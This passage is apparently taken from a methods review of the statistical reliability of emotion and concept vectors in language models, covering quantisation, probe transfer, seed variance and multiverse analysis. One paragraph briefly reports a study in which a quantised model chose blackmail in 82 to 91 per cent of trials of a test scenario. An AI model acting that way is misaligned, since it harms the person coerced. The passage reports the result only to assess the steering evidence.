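$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat w = s\,q$$

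If the largest weight is 0.254, the step is 0.002 and a weight of 0.0313 rounds to 16 steps, or 0.032. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step grows to 0.036. The same weight then rounds to one step, or 0.036, and a weight of 0.015 rounds to zero.

The following estimates assume that the weights are normally distributed and that the largest lies four standard deviations from zero. The two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, divide their bits differently between precision and range.

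| Format | Typical rounding error, relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.02% |
| bf16 | 0.2% |
| INT8 | 0.9% |
| 4-bit, one step size per output | 16% |

Many practical 4-bit methods do better because they give small groups of weights their own step size, or use a sample of calibration texts to decide how to round. *When Flat Minima Fail* avoids calibration texts because they would correct some of the error it measures. In a probing study, the vector would also depend on which calibration texts were used. A paper that reports only the number of bits therefore doesn't fully specify how the model was quantized.

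The errors in the weights change the activations. Write the new activation of text $i$ as $a_i + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $b$ is an offset shared by all texts and $\varepsilon_i$ differs between texts. A difference of means extracted from the quantised model is then

$$v' = v + \bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}$$

where $\bar\varepsilon^{+}$ and $\bar\varepsilon^{-}$ are the average errors in the two classes. The offset $b$ cancels. It also has no effect on a correlation, because it adds the same constant to every score.

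A classifier with a fixed threshold is more vulnerable to a constant offset than a correlation is, because the offset can push texts across the threshold. Varshney compared refitting only a probe's threshold with retraining the whole probe after its activations had changed. After a large shift, refitting the threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy that retraining recovered. When the signal became weaker, it recovered only 17 or 37 per cent, depending on the severity. A loss of accuracy under quantisation therefore doesn't imply that a correlation would fall, unless the researcher has ruled out a simple shift.

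### Variation within 16-bit arithmetic

The order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result slightly, even when the weights and texts stay the same. The numbers bf16 can represent just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 258. The order can depend on the type of processor and the number of texts in each batch.

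*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests how well probes work when numerical precision and batch size change. It uses 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, on activations from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each probe was trained on activations computed at one precision in batches of four texts, then tested on activations computed at other precisions and batch sizes, giving 5,568 transfer measurements. Results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between training precisions, so none was clearly worse.

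The paper also repeated the whole sweep on the stored activations and reproduced every accuracy exactly. This confirms that the probe-training code is repeatable, but the paper did not measure how much a probe would change with a different training seed.

Hollowell checked concept vectors more directly while replicating the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, extracting them at layer 31 in bf16 and again in 32-bit arithmetic, with 40 stories for each of the 171 emotions. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was between 0.99998 and 0.999995, and the lowest for any vector was 0.9998. Running bf16 on different hardware changed the results by a similar amount, about one part in a thousand.

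Differences this small hardly affect a correlation. A cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to an angle of 1.1 degrees. Even if the whole error pointed along an irrelevant direction with 100 times the variance of the relevant one, a correlation of 0.80 would fall only to 0.78. With a cosine of 0.99998, it would still round to 0.80. Hollowell describes the comparison as a spot-check because it covers one layer and a small fraction of the stories.

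The choice between the two 16-bit formats can still matter, because fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Larger values overflow, and later calculations may return "not a number" (NaN). Hollowell found NaNs at layer 31 in fp16 and therefore used bf16.

Overflow may also have affected a cross-model comparison. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models in fp16. For each model, Jeong chose the layer where the emotion vectors were least similar on average. This rule selected layer 9 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned version, and Jeong attributes the change to the later training. But the base model returned NaNs from about layer 12 onwards, so the rule could not have selected layer 15 in that model. Jeong acknowledges that precision may explain part of the model's unusual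 geometry and suggests repeating the extraction in bf16 or 32 bits.

### Jeong's comparison of fp16 and INT8

Jeong's main evidence on quantisation comes from the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In an earlier study, Jeong ran these two models in INT8 to save memory and the smaller models in fp16. That study found emotion vectors depend heavily on whether the model reads emotional texts or writes them. The later paper tries to separate the effects of reading versus writing from those of precision.

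In the reading method, the model processed prepared passages about each emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token. In the writing method, the model wrote its own stories from prompts, and Jeong recorded the activation halfway through each story. Jeong computed the cosine similarities between all pairs of emotion vectors for every version, then took the Spearman correlation between the similarity matrices.

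| Versions compared | Difference according to Jeong | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Reading or writing, both in fp16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| B and C | Eight details of the writing recipe | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| C and D | fp16 or INT8, same writing recipe | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| A and D | Reading in fp16 or writing in INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Jeong concludes that precision has a real effect whose size depends on the model, and that the details of the writing recipe matter even more. Jeong says quantisation destroys most of the matrix's structure in Mistral. If this were generally true, emotion results from 8-bit and 16-bit models would not be comparable.

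### What the four comparisons changed

The definition of version B is inconsistent. In the text, Jeong describes B as the earlier writing recipe in INT8 and calls it operationally identical to D. The second and third rows of the table would then report the same comparison, but their numbers differ by a factor of 11 in Mistral and 16 in Llama.

A figure caption instead describes B as the earlier recipe in fp16. This doesn't resolve the problem, because it would make B the same as C, which Jeong built to match the earlier recipe in all eight details and differ only in precision.

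The list of eight details suggests a third possibility, that B and C used different settings. C used five prompt templates, ten generations per template, greedy decoding, up to 256 tokens, the midpoint of the story, the middle layer, a chat template and subtraction of a neutral mean. B probably used a single prompt, one randomly sampled text, up to 100 tokens, the last token, the best layer, no chat template and subtraction of the mean over all emotions.

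If so, B and C differ in both the measurement and the amount of data. The different means alone could change the similarities a great deal, because subtracting a neutral mean leaves in whatever all the emotional texts share. If B's vector for each emotion comes from one short text, its similarity matrix may be mostly noise. The correlations of 0.019 and 0.033 therefore can't show which of the eight details matters, or whether any of them matters apart from the number of texts.

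The comparison between reading and writing is also confounded, because versions A and C differ in layer, token position and the mean they subtract. Version A takes its vectors from the last token at layer 13 in Mistral or layer 12 in Llama, and subtracts the mean over all emotions. Version C takes them from the midpoint of a story at layer 16 and subtracts a neutral mean.

Only C and D use the same recipe at different precisions. The code for C is a copy of the earlier program, and the only change is that it uses fp16 instead of INT8. However, each version of the model generated its own stories, so C and D differ in their texts as well as their precision.

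### How different texts could lower the agreement

Both C and D used greedy decoding. At some positions two tokens are almost equally probable, and a small rounding error can change which one the software picks. From that point on the stories differ, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In a 256-token story, Jeong records the activation after about 128 tokens. If a change of precision alters the choice at one position in a hundred, the chance that the two texts still match at that point is $0.99^{128}$, or 28 per cent.

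Greedy decoding also produces only one text per prompt, except when rare numerical differences change the output. Jeong reports 50 stories per emotion, ten from each of five templates. Unless the prompts varied within a template, each vector averages about five distinct stories.

A rough formula shows how much this could matter. Let $n$ be the number of distinct texts per emotion and $t$ the total variance of the activations between texts, divided by the squared length of a typical true emotion vector. Let $D$ be the effective number of directions over which that variance spreads, and $c$ the standard deviation of the true cosine similarities between emotions. If the errors of different emotions are independent, two similarity matrices from separate sets of texts should correlate at about

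$$R \approx \frac{c^2}{c^2 + \dfrac{t^2}{n^2 D} + \dfrac{2t}{nD}}$$

In the denominator, the second term comes from chance overlap between the errors in two emotions' vectors, and the third comes from overlap between one emotion's error and the other's true vector. With $t = 10$, $D = 100$ and $c = 0.2$, the expected agreement is as follows.

| Distinct texts per emotion | Expected correlation between two similarity matrices at the same precision |
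|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.90 |

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends strongly on them. Still, five texts per emotion could give an agreement of about 0.33 even if precision had no effect, and Jeong's 0.215 and 0.527 lie on either side of that value. The formula also leaves out errors in the neutral mean, which Jeong estimated from only ten stories and subtracted from every emotion.

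Repeating the same condition would test this explanation, but the paper contains no such repeat for the writing method. Its only repeat is a check of two software libraries, in which Jeong ran the reading method twice on Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999998, and the similarity matrices correlated at 0.99999. Both runs used the same passages, so the check does not measure variation between texts.

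A useful repeat of the fp16 writing condition would need new stories, for example from reworded templates or random sampling, because running it again with greedy decoding should reproduce nearly the same ones. The low agreement between fp16 and INT8 would be strong evidence for an effect of precision if two sets of fp16 stories produced matrices that correlated at 0.9, but no evidence if they correlated at 0.3.

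Jeong also reports that similarity matrices from different models correlate at 0.74 to 0.92 with the reading method, and suggests that even repeated runs of one model with different seeds would rarely agree this closely. This comparison has the same gap, because all twelve models read the same passages, so any peculiarity of those passages affects every matrix and can raise the correlations.

### Whether noise alone fits the results

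In the mixed comparison between A and D, quantising the writing model in Mistral raised its agreement with the fp16 reading method from 0.091 to 0.409. This increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that INT8 destroyed most of the structure. It seems more likely that the fp16 writing result is the unusual one, since it agrees poorly with every other version.

Jeong also reverses the direction of this result at one point, writing that a reader who took the mixed correlation as the effect of precision would overestimate the disagreement in Mistral by a factor of 1.9. The reader would actually underestimate it, because the mixed correlation, 0.409, is higher than the one for precision. In Llama, where the mixed correlation is lower, the reader would overestimate the disagreement.

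Suppose that A, C and D all measure one true similarity matrix and differ only by independent noise. By Spearman's attenuation formula, each correlation is then the square root of the product of two reliabilities. Three correlations determine all three reliabilities, for example

$$R_C = \frac{r_{AC}\, r_{CD}}{r_{AD}}$$

| Version | Implied reliability, Mistral | Implied reliability, Llama |
|---|---|---|
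| A: reading, fp16 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| C: writing, fp16 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| D: writing, INT8 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The Llama results fit this account well. Versions C and D use the same recipe, so they should have similar reliabilities if precision has no effect, and the implied values are 0.58 and 0.48. For Mistral, the implied values are 0.05 and 0.97, which is implausible for two runs of one recipe. Something else may have affected the fp16 run, or the correlations may be very uncertain because they rest on only 20 emotions. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations.

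Jeong's results therefore show that a researcher who re-extracts vectors from a quantised model, using that model's own stories, can get a very different similarity matrix, but they don't establish how much quantisation changes emotion vectors.

The contrast with Hollowell's agreement above 0.9999 has two likely causes. Going from 32 bits to bf16 introduces smaller rounding errors than going from fp16 to INT8. Hollowell also gave both versions the same stories, whereas Jeong's two versions wrote different ones. The size of the effect suggests the difference in stories matters more, and a study of Qwen3-4B that held the text fixed supports this.

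### Probes frozen at 16 bits in Qwen3-4B

In August 2026 an independent researcher published *Study 2 results*, a forum post on whether quantisation changes signs of distress in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The researcher registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then compared the bf16 model with versions rounded to 8, 4 and 3 bits. The 3-bit model had lost much of its general ability, so the researcher treated its results as descriptive only.

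The main test used two probes trained on bf16 activations. One predicted whether the model would end a conversation when it had the option. The other separated conversations where a second language model had rated the first model's frustration as high from those where the rating was low. A control probe, trained in the same way as the frustration probe, identified the task in the conversation, which is unrelated to distress. The researcher froze all three before measuring any quantised model and then ran the same bf16 transcripts through every version.

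Reducing the model's precision to 8 or 4 bits changed the probes' accuracy by only a few thousandths. The study could have detected changes of 0.012 to 0.05, depending on the probe. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also barely changed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it.

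Reporting both accuracy and AUROC helps explain the 3-bit results. The exit probe's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, but its AUROC fell by only 0.05. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a shift in all the scores relative to a fixed threshold, which would have little effect on a correlation.

Reusing a frozen probe and extracting a new vector test different things. *ApexQuant* (2026) applies both tests to two quantised image encoders, one for satellite images and one for tissue samples. Refitting the probe at each precision measures how much information a new classifier can recover. Applying the original probe unchanged measures whether the encoder still produces the representation that the probe learned. The Qwen study tested only the unchanged probe. It found that a usable direction was still present, which suggests that re-extraction from the same texts would also have worked,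 but this doesn't show what the cosine similarity between the old vector and a new one would have been.

### Fixed text against text that each version writes

The Qwen study also measured average scores along two difference-of-means vectors. One represents distress, and the other, the assistant axis, separates the model's default persona from other characters, with lower scores further from the default. The researcher first let each version of the model write its own replies in conversations where a user kept rejecting its answers, then ran the bf16 model's replies through every version.

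| Change from bf16 to 4 bits | Each version's own text | Same bf16 text |
|---|---|---|
| Score along the distress vector | +0.53 | +0.138 |
| Score along the assistant axis | −0.80 | −0.254 |

When both versions of the model were given the same text, about a quarter of the change in distress and a third of the change on the assistant axis remained. The rest depended on what the 4-bit model wrote. The result for distress was similar in an older set of conversations, where the change was 0.377 on each version's own text and 0.139 on the same text. At 8 bits, the changes on the same text were only 0.009 for distress and −0.0125 for the assistant axis.

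Part of the change on fixed text isn't specific to distress. After the registered analysis, the researcher measured the same shift along 32 random directions. The largest was 0.184, so a shift of 0.138 is within the range for random directions. The shift on the assistant axis was 1.4 times the largest shift along a random direction, and the distress shift on each version's own text was about twice the largest random share.

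These are changes in average scores, and they affect a correlation only if the shift differs between items. For distress on fixed text, the mean shift of 0.138 has a t-statistic of 5.9 over 60 scenarios, which implies that the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.18 between scenarios. By comparison, the average scores for different styles of feedback spanned about 5 units. If scenario scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the differences in shift are unrelated to anything else, a correlation of 0.80 with some outside rating would fall only to 0.794. On fixed text, even 4-bit rounding would probably change this correlation by less than a typical choice of layer does.

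Text that each version writes for itself is harder to interpret, because the text and its frustration rating can change together. At 4 bits, the rated frustration of the replies rose by 1.36 points on a ten-point scale. About half of this increase was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the remaining 0.61 points were not statistically significant. A correlation between distress scores and rated frustration could therefore change because the replies became longer, even if the vector measured the same thing as before.

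The study also tested whether lower precision made results less consistent between samples. The researcher had each version answer every scenario ten times and found no significant increase in the spread of distress scores at 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits the spread was slightly smaller than in bf16. This suggests that quantisation shifts the results without making them vary more between runs, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

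The evidence comes from one researcher, one small model and one rounding method. Still, the design separates the effect of precision from the effect of the text, which Jeong's comparison mixes. Applying it to emotion vectors would mean generating one set of stories with the fp16 model and another with the INT8 model, then running both sets through each version to extract vectors. Comparing the two versions' vectors for the same stories would show the effect of precision, and comparing one version's vectors for the two sets of stories would show the effect of the text.

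### Emotion vectors and steering at 4 bits

Some studies extract vectors only from a quantised model. *Gemotions* repeated the emotion study with 171,000 stories written by a Gemini model. It used Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, as the Dejan AI post did. The first component, again the valence axis, explained 32 to 39 per cent of the variance at the 11 layers tested. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.974, close to the 0.987 that Hollowell found in Gemma 2 27B in bf16.

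A recognisable emotion geometry can evidently remain after 4-bit rounding. But *Gemotions* reports no 16-bit run, so nobody can tell which details the rounding changed. For example, its second component separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones but did not clearly match arousal, which could be due to the precision, the model or the stories. Re-extracting the vectors in bf16 from the stored stories would isolate the effect of precision.

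The evidence on steering is weaker. *Gemotions* added or subtracted emotion vectors in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, with 100 trials per condition. The blackmail rate was 86 per cent without steering, 82 per cent with the "calm" vector added and 91 per cent with it subtracted. *Gemotions* presents this as proof of a causal effect, but the difference between adding and subtracting the vector is only 1.9 standard errors, and neither rate differs clearly from the rate without steering.

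Varshney designed a larger test but deferred it. It would build steering vectors from a difference of means and apply them at three bit-widths, using 250 prompts per condition, five data splits, four ways of intervening and three strengths, for 45,000 scored answers in all. The design also allows for quantisation changing the model's behaviour before any steering. For interventions meant to make a behaviour more frequent, it divides the increase by the room left for one:

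$$\frac{\text{rate with steering} - \text{rate without}}{1 - \text{rate without}}$$

If steering raises refusals from 10 to 55 per cent at 16 bits and from 40 to 70 per cent at 4 bits, the raw increases are 45 and 30 percentage points, but the adjusted effect is 0.5 in both cases. A researcher who compared only the raw increases would conclude that quantisation had weakened the vector.

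## How to report a result that varies between runs

Many researchers publish the seed of their extraction run. Anyone who reruns the code with that seed, on the same software and hardware, should get the same vector and correlation, apart from rounding. This makes errors in the computation easier to find, but reproducing the result doesn't show what another seed would have given.

A single run per condition also gives no direct way to estimate noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares small language models trained with 16 combinations of settings. With one seed per combination, the statistical model had as many coefficients as observations, so no data were left to estimate the noise. The paper first estimated it from the spread of the effects, assuming that most settings had no effect. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 in the loss (the models' prediction error), more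 than five times the value of about 0.0018 that repeated runs imply for the same one-seed comparison.

Only more runs can show whether a fixed seed gives typical results. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds two seeds for each of two training methods to its published results from seed 42. The share of problems solved at the first attempt differed by at most 0.0015 between seed 42 and the average of the new runs, while the two methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050. The paper discloses that the new runs used two graphics processors instead of four, because any effect of that change is included in the reported spread.

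### Fixing the recipe before the first run

Before extracting anything, the researcher should write down the recipe, the evaluation items, the number of seeds and the correlation she will report, much as the Qwen3-4B study registered its analysis in advance. She should also decide which settings to average over. Li and Ni average over a setting if the reported result doesn't name it. Nobody reports a correlation "for seed 3", so she can average over seeds, but a correlation may be reported "at layer 20", so each layer needs its own result. In doubtful cases Li and Ni keep the settings separate, because separating settings that agree only loses some statistical power.

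Averaging over a setting that affects the result can hide a reversal. Li and Ni compared language models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which matches neither result. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

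### Repeating the whole extraction

Each run should use a new seed and newly generated texts but compute the correlation over the same evaluation items, so that the spread in correlations comes only from the vectors.

If the runs reuse one corpus, they share its errors, and more runs can't average those out. Suppose the result of a run has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two runs correlate at $\rho$. The mean of $k$ runs then has variance

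$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a hundred runs are about as precise as two independent ones.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was at most about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs. When everything varied except the tuning of the settings, the average was as precise as one from 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. 100 runs took 21 hours whether they varied only the starting weights or everything except the tuning. Tuning the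 settings again for every run would have taken 1,070 hours.

Cost still deters many researchers from repeating runs. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark that tests 12 models on 27 clinical speech tasks, resamples the test predictions instead, on the grounds that repeated training would be too expensive. Resampling measures the error that comes from the choice of test items, but not how much results vary between runs. Cost is a weaker reason not to repeat runs for concept vectors, because the language model needs no training. Nearly all the time goes into generating texts and running the model over them.

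The researcher can avoid much of this work by storing and reusing activations. One pass over a text yields activations at every layer, so if she stores them all, she can later change the layer, contrast, estimator or clean-up without running the model again. For 205,200 stories, the number in Hollowell's replication, storing one average activation vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers per story takes about 1.7 gigabytes per layer. The activations of the evaluation items are the same in every run unless the precision changes. A change of precision requires new passes but not new texts.

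A researcher who can't generate five corpora can split one into five equal parts with no texts in common and extract a vector from each. If the corpus has 1,200 stories per concept, each part has 240. If the standard deviation of the result is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stories, dividing the standard deviation between the parts by $\sqrt{5}$ estimates the standard deviation between full-sized runs. This estimate misses any error that all the texts in the corpus share.

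### Five runs of an invented study

Suppose a researcher extracts a valence vector five times with one recipe and correlates its scores with human ratings of the same 45 words. The correlations, which are invented for this example, are 0.61, 0.70, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.79. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}{k-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0194}{4}} = 0.070$$

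The 95 per cent interval for the mean is

$$\bar r \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.70 \pm 2.776 \times 0.031$$

or 0.61 to 0.79, where 2.776 is the value of Student's $t$ for five runs. This interval estimates what the average would be over a very large number of runs with the same words. It matches the lowest and highest of the five results only by coincidence.

Another team that repeats the extraction once needs a wider interval, because a single run has its own noise:

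$$\bar r \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} = 0.70 \pm 2.776 \times 0.076$$

This gives a range of 0.49 to 0.91. If the other team gets 0.52, its result is outside the interval for the mean but compatible with the original study.

Both formulas assume that results are roughly normally distributed across runs. If the correlations were higher, a symmetric interval could extend past 1. The submission checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against error bars that include impossible values. Calculating the interval on Fisher's scale and converting it back keeps it below 1, and gives 0.42 to 0.86 for one new run.

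Reporting only the best run would overstate the typical result by 0.09. Publishing its seed wouldn't reveal that the run was selected, because anyone who reran the code with that seed would also get 0.79. As with layers, a researcher who needs a single vector can choose it using one set of items and report its correlation on another.

She could also average the five vectors and report one correlation. Averaging removes noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, so the averaged vector may well do better than 0.70. But a single correlation has no spread, and a reader who extracts only one vector still faces the wider interval. It is better to report the averaged vector's result alongside the five separate ones. To estimate the uncertainty of the averaged vector, she can leave out each run in turn, average the other four vectors and compute the correlation $r_{(i)}$. The jackknife standard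 error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_i \bigl(r_{(i)} - \bar r_{(\cdot)}\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar r_{(\cdot)}$ is the mean of the five leave-one-out correlations.

### Adding the uncertainty from the items

The intervals so far apply only to these 45 words. A nested bootstrap includes the choice of words by resampling both runs and items:

1. Draw five runs with replacement from the five runs.
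2. Draw 45 words with replacement from the 45 words, and use this one draw for all the runs.
3. Compute the correlation for each drawn run and average the five results.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

Drawing the words only once per round is essential. If each run had its own draw, the item errors would partly cancel in the average, and the combined standard error in the example would be 0.047 instead of 0.085.

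*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares models trained with three seeds each and reports separate intervals for the variation from test items and the variation between seeds. For the test-item interval, it resamples the 1,000 test items 2,000 times, scores every seed on the same resample each time and averages over the seeds. The seeds themselves stay fixed. The paper doesn't interpret a difference when both intervals include zero.

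Keeping the two calculations apart also avoids a weakness of bootstrapping very few runs. Resampling only the five runs in the example gives an interval of about 0.65 to 0.75, which is more than a third narrower than the one from Student's $t$. With few runs, it is safer to bootstrap only the items and add the run-to-run variance by formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + SE_{\text{items}}^2}$$

For a correlation of 0.70 over 45 words, $SE_{\text{items}}$ is about $(1-0.70^2)/\sqrt{42} = 0.079$. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.031^2 + 0.079^2} = 0.085$.

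The right interval depends on what the reader wants to predict. A team that repeats the extraction with 45 new words faces item sampling error in both the original result and its own.

| Quantity to predict in the invented study | 95% interval, plain scale | 95% interval, Fisher's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over many runs, same 45 words | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| One new run, same 45 words | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
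| Mean over many runs, all words of this kind | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| One new run, 45 new words | 0.43 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.89 |

### How many seeds to run

The benefit of extra seeds shrinks quickly. The next table assumes an observed standard deviation of 0.07 between runs and the same items throughout.

| Runs | Interval for the mean | Interval for one new run | Range for the true standard deviation |
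|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.17 | ± 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| 5 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| 10 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| 20 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Three runs can show that a recipe is unstable, but they are too few to estimate well how unstable it is. Five are a reasonable minimum, and ten are better if the spread itself is a main result. Beyond that, adding items usually reduces the error more than adding runs. In the invented study, increasing the runs from 5 to 20 would shrink the combined standard error by only 5 per cent, while increasing the words from 45 to 90 would shrink it by about a quarter.

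A study of many concepts has too many spreads to list in the text, but it can summarise their distribution. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, does this for 3,264 conditions. For each condition, it computes the gap between the highest and lowest results from three seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap was 0.020, the mean 0.061 and the 90th percentile 0.160. The mean is three times the median because a minority of conditions vary much more than the rest. A study of 171 emotion vectors could summarise the cosine similarities between runs in the same way and name the least stable emotions.

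### Changing one choice at a time

The researcher can now change the layer, contrast or precision while keeping the rest of the recipe. If she uses the same five corpora each time, she can subtract the results corpus by corpus, which removes the noise that both recipes share. All numbers in this example table are invented.

| Recipe | Runs 1 to 5 | Mean (SD) | Change from main recipe (95% interval) |
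|---|---|---|---|
| Main: layer 20, contrast with other emotions, bf16 | 0.61, 0.70, 0.74, 0.66, 0.79 | 0.70 (0.07) | |
| Layer 24 | 0.66, 0.73, 0.79, 0.70, 0.82 | 0.74 (0.07) | +0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |
| Contrast with neutral text | 0.32, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38, 0.52 | 0.42 (0.08) | −0.28 (−0.32 to −0.24) |
| 4-bit weights | 0.60, 0.71, 0.73, 0.66, 0.78 | 0.70 (0.07) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.01) |

Layer 24 beats layer 20 in every pair, by 0.03 to 0.05. The two layers' results overlap so much that we would probably have missed this by comparing unpaired runs. The intervals for the changes apply to these 45 words, and a different layer could do better on another set.

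Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by how often one beats the other in paired runs. They call a difference meaningful if the better method wins often enough (they suggest a threshold of 75 per cent) and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing single runs found a false improvement about 10 per cent of the time and missed a real one about 75 per cent of the time. With 50 paired runs, their criterion reduced these rates to about 5 and 30 per cent.

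A results sentence should make clear what varied and what stayed fixed. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* asks for this, and for a statement of whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. For the invented study, the text could read:

> The correlation between scores and human valence ratings of 45 words averaged 0.70 across five extractions with newly generated stories (standard deviation between runs 0.07, range 0.61 to 0.79). The 95 per cent interval for the mean is 0.61 to 0.78 for these words, and 0.50 to 0.84 when it also includes uncertainty from the choice of words.

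The published data should include the full table, the vectors and every item's score in every run. Readers can then calculate the reliability of the scores or make the paired comparison that Hollowell couldn't make because Claude's values were unpublished.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They found that small changes in the input data or settings led to vastly different circuits, and they also call for routine reporting of stability measures. Their evidence is about circuits, but a concept vector is also an estimate from a sample.

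### Running every reasonable recipe

Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. For example, van der Ben and colleagues found that the effect of the corpus depended heavily on the layer.

A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, where they reanalysed a psychology study in which single women were less religious at fertile times in their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. They listed alternatives for five steps in preparing the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. The consistent combinations produced 120 versions of the first data set. The original analysis had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions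 gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as one would expect if there were no effect.

In a second data set, 88 of 210 versions of the analysis were significant. Whether a version was significant depended mainly on how it defined fertility and relationship status, so better measurement of those two variables would help. Steegen et al. argue that preregistration can't replace this kind of analysis, because it fixes one combination of choices in advance and leaves the others untested.

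Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. They include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. They then plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked below. If there are too many combinations, they run a random subset. They ran 1,728 analyses to test a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 analyses supported the original finding.

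Specification curve analysis also tests all the results together. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* lists this test and the graph as differences from multiverse analysis. To apply the test to a concept vector, the researcher would shuffle the human ratings among the words, recompute the correlation for every recipe with the same shuffled ratings, and record the median. Repeating this many times shows which medians chance alone would produce. The test only checks whether there is any correlation. If most recipes give about 0.70, a correlation is hardly in doubt, and the graph of the range is more useful.

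Storing activations makes it practical to test even a large set of recipes. Two story prompts, two precisions, five layers, two contrasts and three estimators make 120 recipes. Using five seeds for each gives 600 correlations, but the researcher needs only ten corpora, one per prompt and seed, and runs each through the model at both precisions.

### Keeping poor recipes out of the range

A wide range may only reflect the inclusion of bad recipes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out how quickly bad recipes can outnumber good ones. With five choices, two options per choice and only one of them justified, just 1 of the 32 combinations (about 3 per cent) is fully justified. With three options per choice, the share is 0.4 per cent. The median over all combinations then mostly reflects analyses that include at least one unjustified choice.

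In one example of noisy measurement, a 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, but a single item from it would have a reliability of only about 0.14. A study of teenagers' well-being nevertheless included more than 15,000 shortened measures of this kind in its multiverse analysis. Extracting a concept vector from 10 texts instead of 500 is a similar mistake. It predictably weakens the correlation, so a low result is little evidence about whether the finding is robust.

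Before the analysis, Del Giudice and Gangestad ask whether there are grounds to consider the options equivalent. Layers 27 to 34 of Gemma 2 27B, for example, are practically equivalent for emotion vectors. An fp16 extraction that overflows is clearly worse than one in bf16 and should be left out. In a model that nobody has studied, there may be no good reason to prefer a layer halfway through the model over a layer two thirds of the way through. Del Giudice and Gangestad would treat a range of results across such uncertain options as exploratory.

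Researchers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, describe many analysis choices as defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. A researcher could also widen or narrow the range by selectively adding or omitting recipes. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes collecting the options from other researchers. An easier safeguard is to take them from published studies, as Steegen et al. did where possible.

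### Pooled and within-group correlations

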